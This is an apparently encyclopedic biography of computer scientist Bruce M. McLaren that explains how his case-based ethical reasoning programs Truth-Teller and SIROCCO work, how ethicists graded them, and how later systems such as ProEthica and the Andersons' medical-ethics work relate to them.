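# Bruce M. McLaren: a professional biography, from computer models of ethical reasoning to educational technology

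## Training, industry work and a first program about truth-telling, 1981 to 1995

Bruce M. McLaren (born 1959) is an American computer scientist and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University's Human-Computer Interaction Institute in Pittsburgh. He works mainly on educational technology, in particular digital learning games and intelligent tutoring systems, which follow a student's steps and adapt their hints, feedback and problems accordingly. In the 1990s, as a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, he wrote two programs that reason about ethical dilemmas by comparing cases. Truth-Teller, which he built with his adviser Kevin Ashley, compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. SIROCCO, which he wrote for his doctorate, deals with engineering ethics.

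These programs gave McLaren, a specialist in educational software, a place in the history of machine ethics, the study of how machines could reason or behave ethically. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 systems with some ethical theory built in. The oldest is the one Ashley and McLaren described in 1994, and the second oldest, dated 2003, is also McLaren's.

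Some accounts begin with later programs than Truth-Teller. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) says that credit for the first implementation generally goes to Ronald Arkin, whose "ethical governor" screens the actions of military robots. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) names W.D., a program that weighs moral duties, as the first. But Tolmeijer and colleagues list versions of those two systems from 2007 and 2004, so by date alone Truth-Teller preceded both by about a decade. Authors interested in robots may begin later because Truth-Teller neither acted nor chose actions for anyone else.

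### Study and industry work

McLaren first read about artificial intelligence in the late 1970s, for a term paper in a college course on the social consequences of computing, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Built in Pittsburgh* (2026). He earned a bachelor's degree in computer science, cum laude, from Millersville University of Pennsylvania in 1981 and a master's in the same subject from Pittsburgh in 1984. According to the encyclopedia article *Bruce M. McLaren*, he began his industry career as a software engineer at General Electric. He then spent some years at Carnegie Mellon working on AI systems for scheduling factory work, long before he joined its faculty.

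From there he moved to Carnegie Group, a company that had grown out of the university. It built expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge in explicit form and apply it to a narrow class of problems. Its systems diagnosed faults in industrial machinery and translated documents between languages. McLaren worked for the company in Europe and the United States during the "AI winter" of the late 1980s, when funders withdrew because the technology had fallen far short of expectations. He has since told the University of Pittsburgh that his enthusiasm "never diminished".

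In 1990 he returned to Pittsburgh as a part-time student in the university's Intelligent Systems Program while working full time. He received a second master's degree in 1994 and a doctorate in 1999. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (1995), which he wrote with Ashley, lists him under the university but gives a company e-mail address for him, with initials that fit Carnegie Group. So for most of the decade he did his research on ethics while employed outside the university. *Bruce M McLaren*, a profile by Digital Futures, the Stockholm research center that later hosted him, puts his time in the commercial sector at more than 20 years.

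McLaren credits the program with showing him intelligence from the perspectives of computer science, cognitive science, philosophy and psychology. By then he had begun to think about whether AI should imitate human thinking or just accomplish tasks that would count as intelligent, however the machine did them. Truth-Teller is closer to imitation, since it was modeled on how ethicists and lawyers argue.

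### Ashley, HYPO and reasoning from cases

Ashley had a degree from Harvard Law School and had practiced law on Wall Street before he took a doctorate in computer science at the University of Massachusetts under Edwina Rissland. McLaren says Ashley taught him to prefer depth to breadth, to run his studies carefully and to open a paper in a way that makes people want to read on.

*Modelling Legal Argument* (Ashley, 1988) described HYPO, a program that generates arguments about trade-secret disputes. HYPO indexes real court cases by "dimensions", features that tend to favor one side, such as how far the owner of a secret had disclosed it to outsiders or what security measures the owner took. Given a new dispute, it identifies which dimensions apply, retrieves past cases that share them, and ranks those cases by relevance. It then outlines a three-step argument: a point for one side that cites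 a precedent, a response that distinguishes the precedent or cites a counter-example, and a rebuttal. HYPO also creates hypotheticals by altering the facts, to test how much the argument depends on them. Ashley checked its output against the opinions in four actual cases and judged that it compared well with the work of judges and attorneys.

He built it this way because in some domains deduction "hardly works at all". There are too few principles, or the principles conflict, or their terms are undefined, yet people still make and win arguments in those domains. McLaren makes a similar argument about ethics in his chapter *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011). He argues that ethical principles are too abstract for formal deduction, so first-order logic, the standard tool of logicians and mathematicians, does not apply. Philosophers also disagree about which ethical theory is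 best, and a programmer who picks one must still make simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretations before a computer can use it.

"Not applicable" is probably too strong. Logical reasoning was the most common technique among the systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed, so programmers can evidently write ethical rules in logic. It is more defensible to say that logic can express the rule that a professional should disclose inexperience, but that the rule alone does not determine whether it applies to a given lawyer's situation or how much it should weigh against the lawyer's other reasons.

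Case-based reasoning tries to supply that missing part. It means solving a new problem by finding similar past cases and adapting or comparing them, instead of deducing an answer from general rules. Moral philosophy has an older relative of the method in casuistry, which judges a dilemma by comparing it with past or clear-cut cases. Medical ethicists had revived casuistry shortly before McLaren began his studies. McLaren and Ashley took as their guide a procedure that one of them, Carson Strong, had published in 1988:

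1. Identify the mid-level principles and the duties of particular roles that bear on the situation.
2. Identify the possible courses of action.
3. Identify the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ.
4. For each course of action, find a paradigm case, real or invented, in which that action would be justifiable, and name the principle that justifies it.
5. Decide which paradigm the present case most resembles.

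Truth-Teller supplies only the kind of comparison that the last step of this procedure needs, and people do the rest. It also does only part of what the term case-based reasoning covers, because a person picks the two cases and the program doesn't transfer a conclusion from one to the other.

McLaren took from HYPO the idea of comparing cases symbol by symbol to build arguments in a field where nobody can prove an answer. He and Ashley added reasoning about reasons. They observed that people find it hard to combine very abstract knowledge (principles) with very specific knowledge (cases). Reasons fall between the two. Their program would compare cases to decide whether a reason applies more strongly in one than in another. It did not inherit HYPO's ability to handle hypotheticals, which later caused them problems.

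Tolmeijer and colleagues class Truth-Teller as particularist, one of only two systems in their survey to fit that heading alone. According to Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) in *Computational Machine Ethics*, particularists regard ethical theories as rules of thumb and want each situation evaluated on its own. That label describes Truth-Teller less well than casuistry, the tradition its makers named. The program attaches general principles to reasons and gives extra weight to the reasons that have them, so it is particularist only in a loose sense.

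### How Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas

The worked example in the 1995 paper pairs a lawyer's dilemma with a baseball coach's. Victor is a young lawyer who runs his own business. A client needs a complex transaction of a kind Victor has never handled, and he must decide whether to tell the client so. Terry coaches a little league team and discovers halfway through the season that the star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit. Terry must decide whether to ignore this.

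Truth-Teller receives these stories as symbols rather than natural language, as *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* points out. Each case is a network that represents the decision-maker, the person who would hear the truth, anyone else affected, the relationships among them, the possible actions, and the reasons for each action. In Terry's case, the league authority would hear the truth, and the others affected are Sammie, Sammie's teammates and the players on other teams. Victor and Terry can only speak or keep silent, but some cases include a third option. In one, Rick knows that his father is having an affair and his mother does not, and Rick could talk to his father before deciding whether to tell her.

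| Case | Reasons to tell the truth | Reasons to keep silent |
|---|---|---|
| Victor | The client's right to information as a consumer; the client's right to know of professional inexperience; avoiding an unknown future harm to the client; goodwill that may benefit Victor later | Financial gain for Victor; professional status for Victor |
| Terry | An example of honesty for the children; fairness under the rules of the game | Competitive advantage for the team; sparing Sammie distress |

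Two hierarchies underlie the individual cases. One classifies about 80 relationships, from family ties to dealings between seller and customer, and groups them under broader types such as high-trust and authority relations. The other classifies reasons. Its top level, which draws on the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying*, consists of fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. Every other reason falls under one of these four.

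The comparison then runs in four phases. In the first, alignment, the program pairs whatever the two cases have in common and marks what is left over. Telling the truth is a possible action in both cases, so those actions match exactly. Victor's two disclosure reasons and Terry's reason to uphold the rules of a game look quite different, but all three fall under fairness, so the program links them at that level. Terry's wish to set an example for children has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program labels it a distinction.

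In the next step, qualification, heuristic rules attach tags to each reason. The rules rate the client's right to know that Victor is inexperienced high on trust and duty, because a professional adviser owes a client both. They tag it as principled, because the network links it to an ethical principle about professionals on whom others depend, and as altruistic, because it benefits the client and not Victor. Its criticality, meaning how grave the consequences are, is average because the story mentions nothing grave. Terry's fairness reason gets the same tags, except that trust and duty are average, because a coach does not ordinarily owe opposing players what a lawyer owes a client.

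With the tags in place the program can compare strengths. Reason X is stronger than reason Y if either of two conditions holds:

- X has higher criticality than Y; or
- X ranks above Y on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and being principled, and ranks below Y on none of them.

Victor's reason and Terry's are equally critical, so the first condition doesn't decide between them. Victor's is ahead on trust and duty and behind on nothing, so the fairness reason is stronger in his case. The rule uses no numerical weights. If two reasons were equally critical, but one had more trust behind it and the other were more altruistic, neither would be stronger. That caution seems right, because there is no agreed way to weigh trust against altruism. Read literally, the two conditions can contradict each other. A reason with graver consequences but less trust behind it could be both stronger and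 weaker than its rival, unless the program decides on criticality first.

During qualification, the program also compares the actions as a whole. It tags telling the truth as fully principled only for Terry, because both of Terry's reasons for it rest on principles, while one of Victor's, the hope of future goodwill, does not.

Marshaling selects from this material, because there is more than a reader would want. The program first assigns the pair of dilemmas to one of five contexts. Two dilemmas may be comparable because they share reasons on both sides of the question, or because their possible consequences are similarly critical. They may share reasons on one side only. Or they may be incomparable, either because no reasons match or because much more is at stake in one of them. The Victor and Terry dilemmas share fairness as a reason to speak and benefit as a reason to keep quiet, so they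 belong to the first context. For that context, the program presents the similarities first and then collects whatever would support an argument that one of the two has the better case for telling the truth. It uses the fairness link twice, as a similarity at the general level and as a difference when the details are compared.

In the last phase, interpretation, the program turns the selection into English. Each context has its own route through a network of sentence types, and the program produces roughly one sentence per step along that route. The text on Victor and Terry begins with the similarity of their dilemmas and a list of the reasons they share. It then gives reasons for thinking that each has the stronger basis for honesty. For Victor, the reason is the higher trust and duty between him and his client. For Terry, the reasons are that children may learn from the example, that the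 competitive advantage is probably small, and that Terry's motives for honesty are wholly principled and altruistic, while Victor's are partly selfish.

The text ends there, without a ruling on what either man should do or which argument wins. Some later writers have missed this. CogSci Summaries, a website with notes on Anderson and Anderson's early case for the field, *Machine Ethics* (2007), describes Truth-Teller as a system that must reason about when to tell the truth. Tolmeijer and colleagues classify it among systems that provide judgments. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* more accurately describes it as a program that avoids moral judgments. Truth-Teller's makers did, however, build some moral judgment into it when they decided which relationships carry high trust and which reasons fall under fairness.

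The program's comparisons depend heavily on context. Another one pairs Victor with Josh, who meets a man he recognizes from the newspaper as a murderer at large. The man has killed two of his three ex-wives, and he asks Josh where the third, Josh's neighbor Judy, lives. This time the program begins with the difference in stakes. Josh's decision is "life critical", so the dilemmas are hard to compare, and the program does not argue which man has the better case for honesty. It gives Josh's reasons for silence, then lists Victor's reasons for and against telling the truth as far less critical.

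### The ethicists' grades

McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade Truth-Teller's output. In the first test, each grader received 22 short texts. Truth-Teller had produced 20 of them from random pairs of cases, so that McLaren and Ashley could not show only its best work. A graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor had written the other two. The graders knew that the set included both human and computer texts, but not which were which or how many there were of each. They were asked to mark the texts like short answers from college undergraduates, to ignore clumsy prose unless it damaged the substance, and to give separate grades from 1 to 10 for reasonableness, completeness and sensitivity to context.

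In the second test, the same graders read five more program texts, each comparing Victor's case with another, and graded the five as a set.

| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 program comparisons, random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 human comparisons | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 program comparisons, all with Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The human texts averaged between one and a half and two points higher than the program's. One of them had the best mean on all three scales (9, 8.8 and 8.8), so the other must have averaged about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8. Two of the program's 20 comparisons scored higher than that second text on every scale. McLaren and Ashley found this encouraging and called the program "somewhat successful". They considered its comparisons mostly reasonable, though not as good as people's.

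They also acknowledged the test's limits. Two texts were too small a sample of human work, and the human writers had not compared the same pairs of cases as the program, which ruled out a direct comparison of their answers with the program's. They considered a stricter design premature, since this was a formative evaluation meant to find out whether the program was within human range and where it needed work.

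The second test's higher scores call for caution. Context sensitivity went from the program's lowest mark to its highest, which McLaren and Ashley attributed at least partly to graders seeing the program adapt as the same case was compared with different cases. That is plausible, but the graders gave one mark per scale for the whole set, whereas in the first test they had marked each text, and the second test included no human texts for comparison. The paper thanks five people for taking part, including Carson Strong, whose procedure McLaren and Ashley hoped eventually to put into a program. He was well qualified to judge, but may have been favorably disposed towards the work. Even so, most of the field has done less evaluation. Over half of the systems in the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues had no evaluation or only an informal one.

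The graders' written comments were arguably more useful than the grades. Several objected that the program never considered hypotheticals. It treated the facts of each case as fixed, while an ethicist would want to know whether the answer changes if, say, Victor has time to learn the work or Sammie is three days over age instead of three months. Ashley's earlier program HYPO had used hypotheticals of this kind in trade secret cases in the 1980s. McLaren and Ashley accepted that hypotheticals would require a richer representation of reasons, actions and actors, and they were considering a method of altering cases similar to HYPO's.

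The graders also tended to distrust highly abstract matches. One questioned the program's grouping of professional status and financial gain under "producing benefit". The authors thought the hierarchy might be at fault and perhaps needed a narrower category for selfish benefits from a job. They also thought that people who reflect on ethical dilemmas might simply look for exact matches between reasons, in which case the authors would have to find out when, if ever, an abstract match is worth pointing out.

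## The doctoral system SIROCCO and its successors, 1995 to 2026

Truth-Teller compared two cases that a person had already picked. Someone with a real ethical problem may not know which past case to compare it with, and a professional body may have decided hundreds. For his doctorate, McLaren built SIROCCO (System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and Codes), a program to find the past cases and principles that bear on a new dilemma. He also moved from truth-telling to engineering ethics, which already had a large published record of decisions.

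### The Board and its opinions

That record is the work of the Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). NSPE says it created the Board in 1954 to give expert opinions on how the society's code of ethics applies to specific circumstances. The society's president appoints the Board's seven licensed members. The Board has issued more than 650 opinions, up from just over 400 when McLaren was finishing his doctorate. The subjects include gifts, plagiarism, political contributions and engineers who accept a job and then turn it down.

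NSPE's *BER Case 92-6* (1992) shows the usual form of an opinion. A technician at an environmental engineering firm samples the contents of drums on a client's property. From experience, he thinks the contents are probably hazardous waste, which would mean notifying the authorities and following legal rules for disposal. His supervisor, Engineer B, tells him to only document the samples. Because the client gives the firm other business, Engineer B tells the client that the drums contain "questionable material" and suggests removing them. The client has another firm take them away.

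The questions, the relevant parts of the code, a discussion and the conclusions follow the facts. For Case 92-6, the Board listed the preamble and nine provisions, discussed two of its earlier cases, and found that Engineer B had acted unethically. It found that he should have told the client that he suspected hazardous material and should have recommended lawful disposal.

### Defining a principle by its cases

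The code had 74 provisions in the late 1990s. Most gave only very general guidance, and some conflicted with others. McLaren's dissertation, *Assessing the Relevance of Cases and Principles Using Operationalization Techniques* (1999), rests on a claim about how a board makes decisions with such provisions, which he states in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (2003). He argues that such principles are difficult or impossible to define intensionally, meaning by conditions from which one could deduce whether they apply, but that experts link principles to the facts of particular cases when they justify their conclusions. Over time, those links amount to an extensional definition, consisting of the cases to which the experts have applied the principle.

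Provision I.1 of the code requires engineers to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public "paramount". Under one possible intensional definition, an engineer violates the provision by knowing of a danger to the public and failing to report it. That definition is hard to apply to Case 92-6. Nobody had analyzed the samples, so Engineer B had a technician's opinion but no proof. He did report something, though vaguely, and the definition doesn't specify whether he had to report to the client or to the government.

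The extensional definition of the same provision includes these decisions, all of which the Board discusses in Case 92-6:

- In Case 89-7, an engineer inspecting the structure of an occupied apartment building learned from the client that its electrical and mechanical systems violated safety codes. He mentioned this briefly in a confidential report and told no one else. The Board held that he should have reported the violations to the public authorities.
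- In Case 90-5, an engineer working for a landlord's attorney found structural defects that he believed were an immediate threat to the tenants. He kept quiet when the attorney told him the information was confidential. The Board held that he should not have concealed it.
- In Case 92-6, Engineer B had promised no confidentiality at all, and the Board held that vague words to the client were not enough.

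The list also indicates how provision I.1 relates to provision III.4, which forbids engineers to disclose a client's confidential information. Safety prevailed in the first two cases, where the engineers had a duty of confidentiality or believed they had one. NSPE's Board added that the tension might be resolved differently on other facts. The list continues to grow, and the Board returned to Case 92-6 in a later opinion about an alleged hazardous-material processing facility.

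McLaren calls what the Board does here operationalization, meaning that experts make an abstract principle usable by linking it to the facts of particular cases. He and Ashley identified several techniques for doing this in the Board's opinions. They labeled the one in Case 92-6 "Define Code Superiority" because, in their reading, the Board decided that duties to the public override duties to the client.

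Their reading is reasonable, but it is an interpretation. The Board wrote that Engineer B seemed less concerned with the client's confidentiality than with keeping a good customer, so the conflict between two duties was weaker than the label implies. McLaren and Ashley also summarized the ruling as requiring a report to the client "or appropriate authorities", whereas the Board's conclusions mention only the client. Even noting which principle an opinion operationalizes, and how, requires the reader's judgment.

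An extensional definition also has a gap, because it covers only the cases on its list. Applying it to a new case requires a way to tell which listed cases the new one resembles, which SIROCCO was meant to provide.

### Turning a story into a chronology

McLaren and Ashley described the program while it was still under construction, in a paper for the conference volume *Case-Based Reasoning Research and Development* (1999), edited by Althoff, Bergmann and Branting. They called Truth-Teller's way of representing cases "impoverished". Truth-Teller recorded the issues in a dilemma, while the new program would record what happened and in what order.

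It could not read English, so McLaren designed a restricted language for the purpose, the Ethics Transcription Language. Its vocabulary had 70 types of actors and objects, 190 "fact primitives" (verb phrases such as "hires the services of" or "believes") and 11 expressions for time. A person transcribing a case works through these steps:

1. List the actors and objects and give each a type. Engineer B is an engineering manager, and the samples are test samples.
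2. Write the story as a numbered list of short sentences, each built around one fact primitive. One sentence can contain another, as in "Technician A believes (the samples may be hazardous material)".
3. Mark the facts whose ethics are in question.
4. Give every fact at least one time expression, such as "after the conclusion of 9" or "occurs during 3".

For a past case, the person also records the Board's conclusions, the provisions and cases it cited, and what McLaren and Ashley called code instantiations. A code instantiation links a provision to the questioned fact, the other critical facts, and the order in which they occurred. These instantiations represent the extensional definition in the program.

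Case 92-6 was transcribed as 14 facts. The two in question are that Engineer B gave the client limited information about the site and that he did not pass on the technician's belief about the samples. The time expressions show that both came after the technician had told him. But the transcription omits Engineer B's suggestion to remove the drums and the client's other business with the firm, which was his motive and which the Board stressed in its discussion.

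Some loss of this kind is unavoidable in a language that a program can match. Karl Branting's earlier program GREBE, which dealt with workers' compensation, let people describe cases more freely, but differences in how they described similar events could make its matching fail. To try to keep descriptions consistent, McLaren and Ashley used a website that offered a tutorial, definitions, 47 transcribed examples and an automatic check for errors of form. At least six people around the United States used it and added 35 cases. Transcribers could still differ about which facts were relevant, which ones the text only implied, and which of several near-synonyms to choose.

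### From Case 92-6 to a list of suggestions

Retrieval has two stages, an approach that McLaren and Ashley borrowed from research on analogy. The first is fast and crude. For each case the program stores a content vector, which is a count of how often each fact primitive occurs. To compare two cases it multiplies the counts for each primitive and adds up the products (in mathematical terms, it takes the dot product of the two vectors). For Case 92-6 and the apartment building of Case 89-7 the sum is 10:

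| Fact primitive | Count in 92-6 | Count in 89-7 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires the services of | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Knows | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Informs that | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Instructs to | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Provides limited information to | 1 | 1 | 1 |

That score ranked Case 89-7 fourth among the 63 other cases then in the collection, which is a good result because the Board itself relied on Case 89-7. The sum also shows how crude the method is. Case 92-6 uses "informs that" twice, once for the technician telling Engineer B about the samples and once for Engineer B *not* telling the client. The vector counts both the same way, and together they contribute the largest share of the score. The vector also doesn't record who did what to whom, or when.

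The second stage is slower and is meant to correct this. It takes the best candidates from the first stage (McLaren and Ashley thought there should be about ten) and tries to map the new case onto each one, fact to fact and actor to actor, taking the order of events into account. There are many possible mappings, so the finished program uses A* search, which keeps a set of partial mappings, estimates how good each could become, and extends the most promising one first. Code instantiations narrow the search further by indicating which few facts mattered to the Board.

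They also connect a match to a suggestion. Suppose a past case links provision I.1 to an engineer who learns of a hazard and then gives the client only part of the information. If the new case contains matching facts in the same order, the match supports suggesting both provision I.1 and the past case, even if the two stories otherwise have little in common. The program outputs a set of provisions and past cases for the user to consider. For Case 92-6, a good answer would contain Cases 89-7 and 90-5 and provisions such as I.1 and III.4, because the Board relied on them.

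McLaren and Ashley wanted SIROCCO to give engineers and students better access to the Board's experience, and eventually to build it into an intelligent tutoring system. They did not intend it to decide whether Engineer B acted ethically, and it doesn't. The precedents it lists can still suggest an answer, because the retrieved opinions contain the Board's verdicts. A user who reads in Case 89-7 that silence was unethical has a strong hint about Case 92-6, but can see where the hint came from and argue that the cases differ.

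### What the experiments measured

The paper in Althoff and colleagues' volume tested only the first stage, on 64 cases. McLaren and Ashley needed an independent standard for which cases are relevant to each other and found none, so they made one out of the Board's citations. It has two parts. The first measures how far two cases cite the same provisions:

F = (β² + 1)PR / (β²P + R)

Here R is the share of the second case's provisions that the first case also cites, and P is the share of the first case's provisions that the second also cites. Different provisions from the same branch of the code count as partial matches. McLaren and Ashley set β to 2 to give R more weight, because they judged that shared provisions are much better evidence of relevance than unshared provisions are of irrelevance.

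The second part is 1 divided by the number of citation steps between the cases. A direct citation gives 1, a shared citation to a third case gives 0.5, and no connection gives 0. The overall score counts provisions twice as heavily as cases:

citation overlap = (2 × provision overlap + case overlap) / 3

Case 92-6 cites Case 89-7 directly, so the pair would score at least a third even if they had no provision in common.

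For each of the 64 cases, the program retrieved its ten best matches from the other 63. McLaren and Ashley counted another case as relevant if its citation overlap with the original case reached a threshold. They then calculated recall, the share of relevant cases that the program retrieved, at stricter and looser thresholds. Ten cases drawn at random from 63 would include, on average, about 16% of any relevant set. The program did significantly better than that at every threshold (at the 0.001 level), and its recall rose as the threshold became stricter, up to a threshold of about 0.8. At the stricter thresholds, though, McLaren and Ashley left out of the average any case with no sufficiently relevant partner, so the test is weak evidence of what a user would get when the collection contains nothing useful.

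They also tried matching facts at three more general levels, where "employs" and "hires the services of" count as the same kind of event. Exact matching did at least as well at every threshold. This agrees with Truth-Teller's graders, who had distrusted very abstract matches, but there were exceptions. In Case 70-4, no other case contained the two most critical facts in exactly that form, and matching at a more general level raised recall from 0 to 1. Case 77-11 failed for a different reason. Its chronology had 17 facts, and the routine ones produced so many matches that they obscured the few that mattered.

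McLaren and Ashley expected code instantiations to help with such failures, and tested this on the completed program. In *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases* (2000), they reported that a program with operationalization information predicted the relevant principles and cases more accurately than competing approaches without it. McLaren's 2003 article describes an ablation experiment, in which a researcher removes part of a system to see how much it contributed. SIROCCO did better than a version of itself without the operationalization information. In a second comparison, it also did better than a full-text retrieval program, which searches the words of the opinions.

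The ablation is better evidence for the dissertation's thesis than the comparison with full-text search. Both versions of SIROCCO worked from the same kind of hand-made transcriptions, so the difference between them can be attributed to the links between principles and facts. In the search comparison, only SIROCCO relied on people to read each case and write out its facts in a standard form, so part of its lead may have come from their work rather than from the Board's operationalizations. That hardly matters to an engineer choosing between SIROCCO and full-text search, as long as someone is willing to transcribe the cases.

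The main obstacle was transcribing cases into the program's language, which McLaren and Ashley conceded was "by no means easy or quick". By 1999 the program had 64 of the Board's roughly 400 opinions, and every new opinion would also need to be transcribed. An engineer would have to learn the language and transcribe a problem before getting any help with it. That is a lot of work for someone who could search the opinions by keyword in a few minutes.

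### ProEthica and the return to the opinions

Large language models can now do much of that transcription. *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025) introduced ProEthica, a Drexel University system that applies these models to the same NSPE opinions. Christopher Rauch criticizes SIROCCO because it had no integration with language models and no ontology (a formal vocabulary of concepts and their relations) that would carry over to other professions. The lack of language models is hardly a fault in a program from the 1990s, but the criticism about ontology is fair, since McLaren's 190 fact primitives came from engineering cases and would need rebuilding for nurses or accountants.

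Rauch and Weber (2026), in *ProEthica*, say that the system builds on McLaren's approach of defining principles through specific cases. A language model goes through each case in three passes and extracts nine kinds of component:

- In the first pass it extracts roles, states (such as an engineer's lack of competence with AI) and resources, which include provisions of the code.
- In the second it extracts principles, obligations, constraints and capabilities.
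- In the third it extracts actions and events, along with their order in time and their causes.

The ontology limits what the model may produce by defining each component precisely, and a person reviews the result after every pass. Rauch and Weber demonstrate this on Case 24-2, in which an engineer uses AI in design work. The three passes produced more than 130 components, compared with the 14 facts that McLaren and Ashley used for Case 92-6. The reviewer edited five definitions, approved three new classes and adjusted one causal chain. The program then identified conflicts, such as the one between timely delivery and proper validation, and listed alternatives the engineer had not pursued, such as hiring a specialist or declining the project. It also offered 23 similar precedents.

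People still have a part in the encoding, but they now correct a draft instead of writing one. This makes a larger collection practical, though a reviewer faced with more than 130 plausible entries may approve some that a careful transcriber would never have written. Like McLaren, Rauch presents the system as an aid to human judgment, not a replacement for it.

*Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (Rauch and Weber, 2027) reports the largest test so far. Across 119 cases, its structured methods scored 3 to 8 times the random baseline at recovering the precedents that the Board had cited. They also outperformed a method that compares whole sections of the opinions by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Rauch's dissertation, *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional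 ethics evaluation* (2026), adds a user study in which evaluators with engineering training judged each of the program's five analytical views of a case helpful.

The published results can't establish whether ProEthica retrieves better than SIROCCO did. A multiple of the random baseline depends on the size of the collection and the length of the list retrieved. In the 1999 test, random selection would find about 16% of the relevant cases, so even a perfect program could have scored only 6.3 times the baseline, and a factor of 8 was impossible. The two projects also counted different things as correct. Rauch and Weber looked for precedents that the Board had cited, while the 1999 benchmark also counted shared provisions and indirect citations. SIROCCO's later experiments measured how well it predicted principles as well as cases.

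A more important difference may be in the inputs. SIROCCO's first stage matched cases on their facts alone. In the demonstration on Case 24-2, ProEthica received text that included the Board's analysis and conclusions, and the extracted resources included provisions of the code. If the retrieval test used representations made the same way, some of the similarity between a case and its precedents would come from the Board's reasoning, which isn't available for a new problem. A fair comparison would give both programs only the facts of the same new cases and score them against the same citations.

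## Views on machines and ethical decisions, 2005 onward

McLaren and Ashley first presented Truth-Teller and SIROCCO to specialists in case-based reasoning and cognitive science. The programs had a more obvious audience by fall 2005, when computer scientists and philosophers met in Crystal City, Virginia, for a symposium on machine ethics, which its organizers still called a newly emerging field. The proceedings, published by AAAI (2005), then the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, contain 19 papers, including one on whether a computer could apply Kant's categorical imperative and another on using formal logic to prove that a robot takes only permissible actions.

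In "Lessons in Machine Ethics from the Perspective of Two Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning", McLaren described his two programs, what he had learned from building and testing them, and why such programs are hard to build. He also planned an intelligent tutoring system that would teach ethics and be based on one of the two programs.

SIROCCO would have been better suited to teaching than to advising engineers, because a set of exercises could be transcribed into the program's language once and reused with every class. But McLaren doesn't seem to have built the tutor. The 2011 version of *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* cites PETE, software for teaching ethics that Ilya Goldin, Ashley and Rosa Pinkus introduced in 2001, before McLaren announced his plan. He also cites his own tutoring research there, but it is about polite tutors and creativity in students' online discussions.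 Other researchers built an ethics tutor for children that uses interactive stories to teach basic virtues.

### The 2006 article

*Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* first appeared in the July/August 2006 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a special issue on machine ethics. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson reprinted it in their 2011 collection *Machine Ethics*. McLaren begins by asking how machines can "support or, even more significantly, replace humans in performing ethical reasoning", a question he attributes to researchers in machine ethics. The phrase "more significantly" is weak evidence that he wanted machines to replace humans, since it could just mean that replacement would be the bigger achievement. He then calls ethical reasoning "as difficult a task as there is for AI scientists and engineers" and gives three reasons.

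One is that abstract principles resist formal deduction, the argument that had already led him to work with cases.

His second reason is the lack of an agreed ethical theory. He lists Aristotle's virtue theory, Kant's ethics of respect for persons, two forms of utilitarianism, and W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which are obligations that hold unless a stronger one overrides them. The choice of theory affects both a program's answer and the facts it needs. For the baseball coach in Truth-Teller's example, a utilitarian program would need information about how upset the over-age player would be. A Kantian program would need to state the rule the coach is acting on and test whether everyone could follow it.

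The Andersons' version of act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its consequences, shows why a programmer who has chosen a theory still has subjective choices to make. For each action, it calculates

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

where the sum covers everyone affected and intensity runs from −2 to 2. Suppose that reporting the player would certainly cause the child three days of distress at −2, for a total of −6. Suppose also that each of 12 opposing players has a 50% chance of one day's pleasure at intensity 1, for a total of 6. The result is zero, so reporting is no better or worse than a silence that affects nobody. If someone rates the opponents' pleasure at 2 instead, reporting wins by 6. The arithmetic is trivial, and the answer depends on a number that somebody had to guess.

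McLaren's third reason, given in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, is that the beliefs and principles people use in ethical decisions vary, are poorly understood, and are often "inextricably intertwined with religious beliefs". He asks how anyone could put such characteristics into a program. This reason is now more dated than the other two. Language models learn many moral beliefs from text without anyone formalizing them, although that doesn't settle which beliefs a machine should act on.

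In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), Vivek Nallur found that there was still no consensus on which theory suits a given domain or which technique suits a given theory. There was also no settled way to validate the resulting programs objectively. Nallur suggests that ethics for specific domains might be a useful intermediate step. McLaren had already taken that step in the 1990s with SIROCCO, which used one profession's code and the decisions of its review board as the standard.

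McLaren responded to these obstacles by giving programs a narrower task. He wrote that SIROCCO should supply "the basic information with which a human reasoner" could answer an ethical question and then argue for the answer. He left out deduction and decision-making because of "the ill-defined nature of problem solving in ethics". Even at this narrower task, the program did worse than an ethics review board.

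### The Andersons' alternative

The Andersons thought McLaren had given up too early. They argued that ethics as a whole may be ill-defined, but a narrow part of it might not be. They also thought people who wanted advice would find a program's decisions useful when they matched those in earlier cases.

They had begun with W.D. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* describes it as using machine learning to classify actions as moral or immoral, calibrated by experts' judgments. They then turned to medicine, where they believed ethicists agreed more often than in business or law. They chose a single dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health-care worker has recommended, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

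Three duties bear on the choice: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. For each action, the Andersons recorded how far it satisfies or violates each duty. An invented example is a patient who refuses an important injection out of an irrational fear of needles:

| Action | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Try again | −1 | 2 | 2 |

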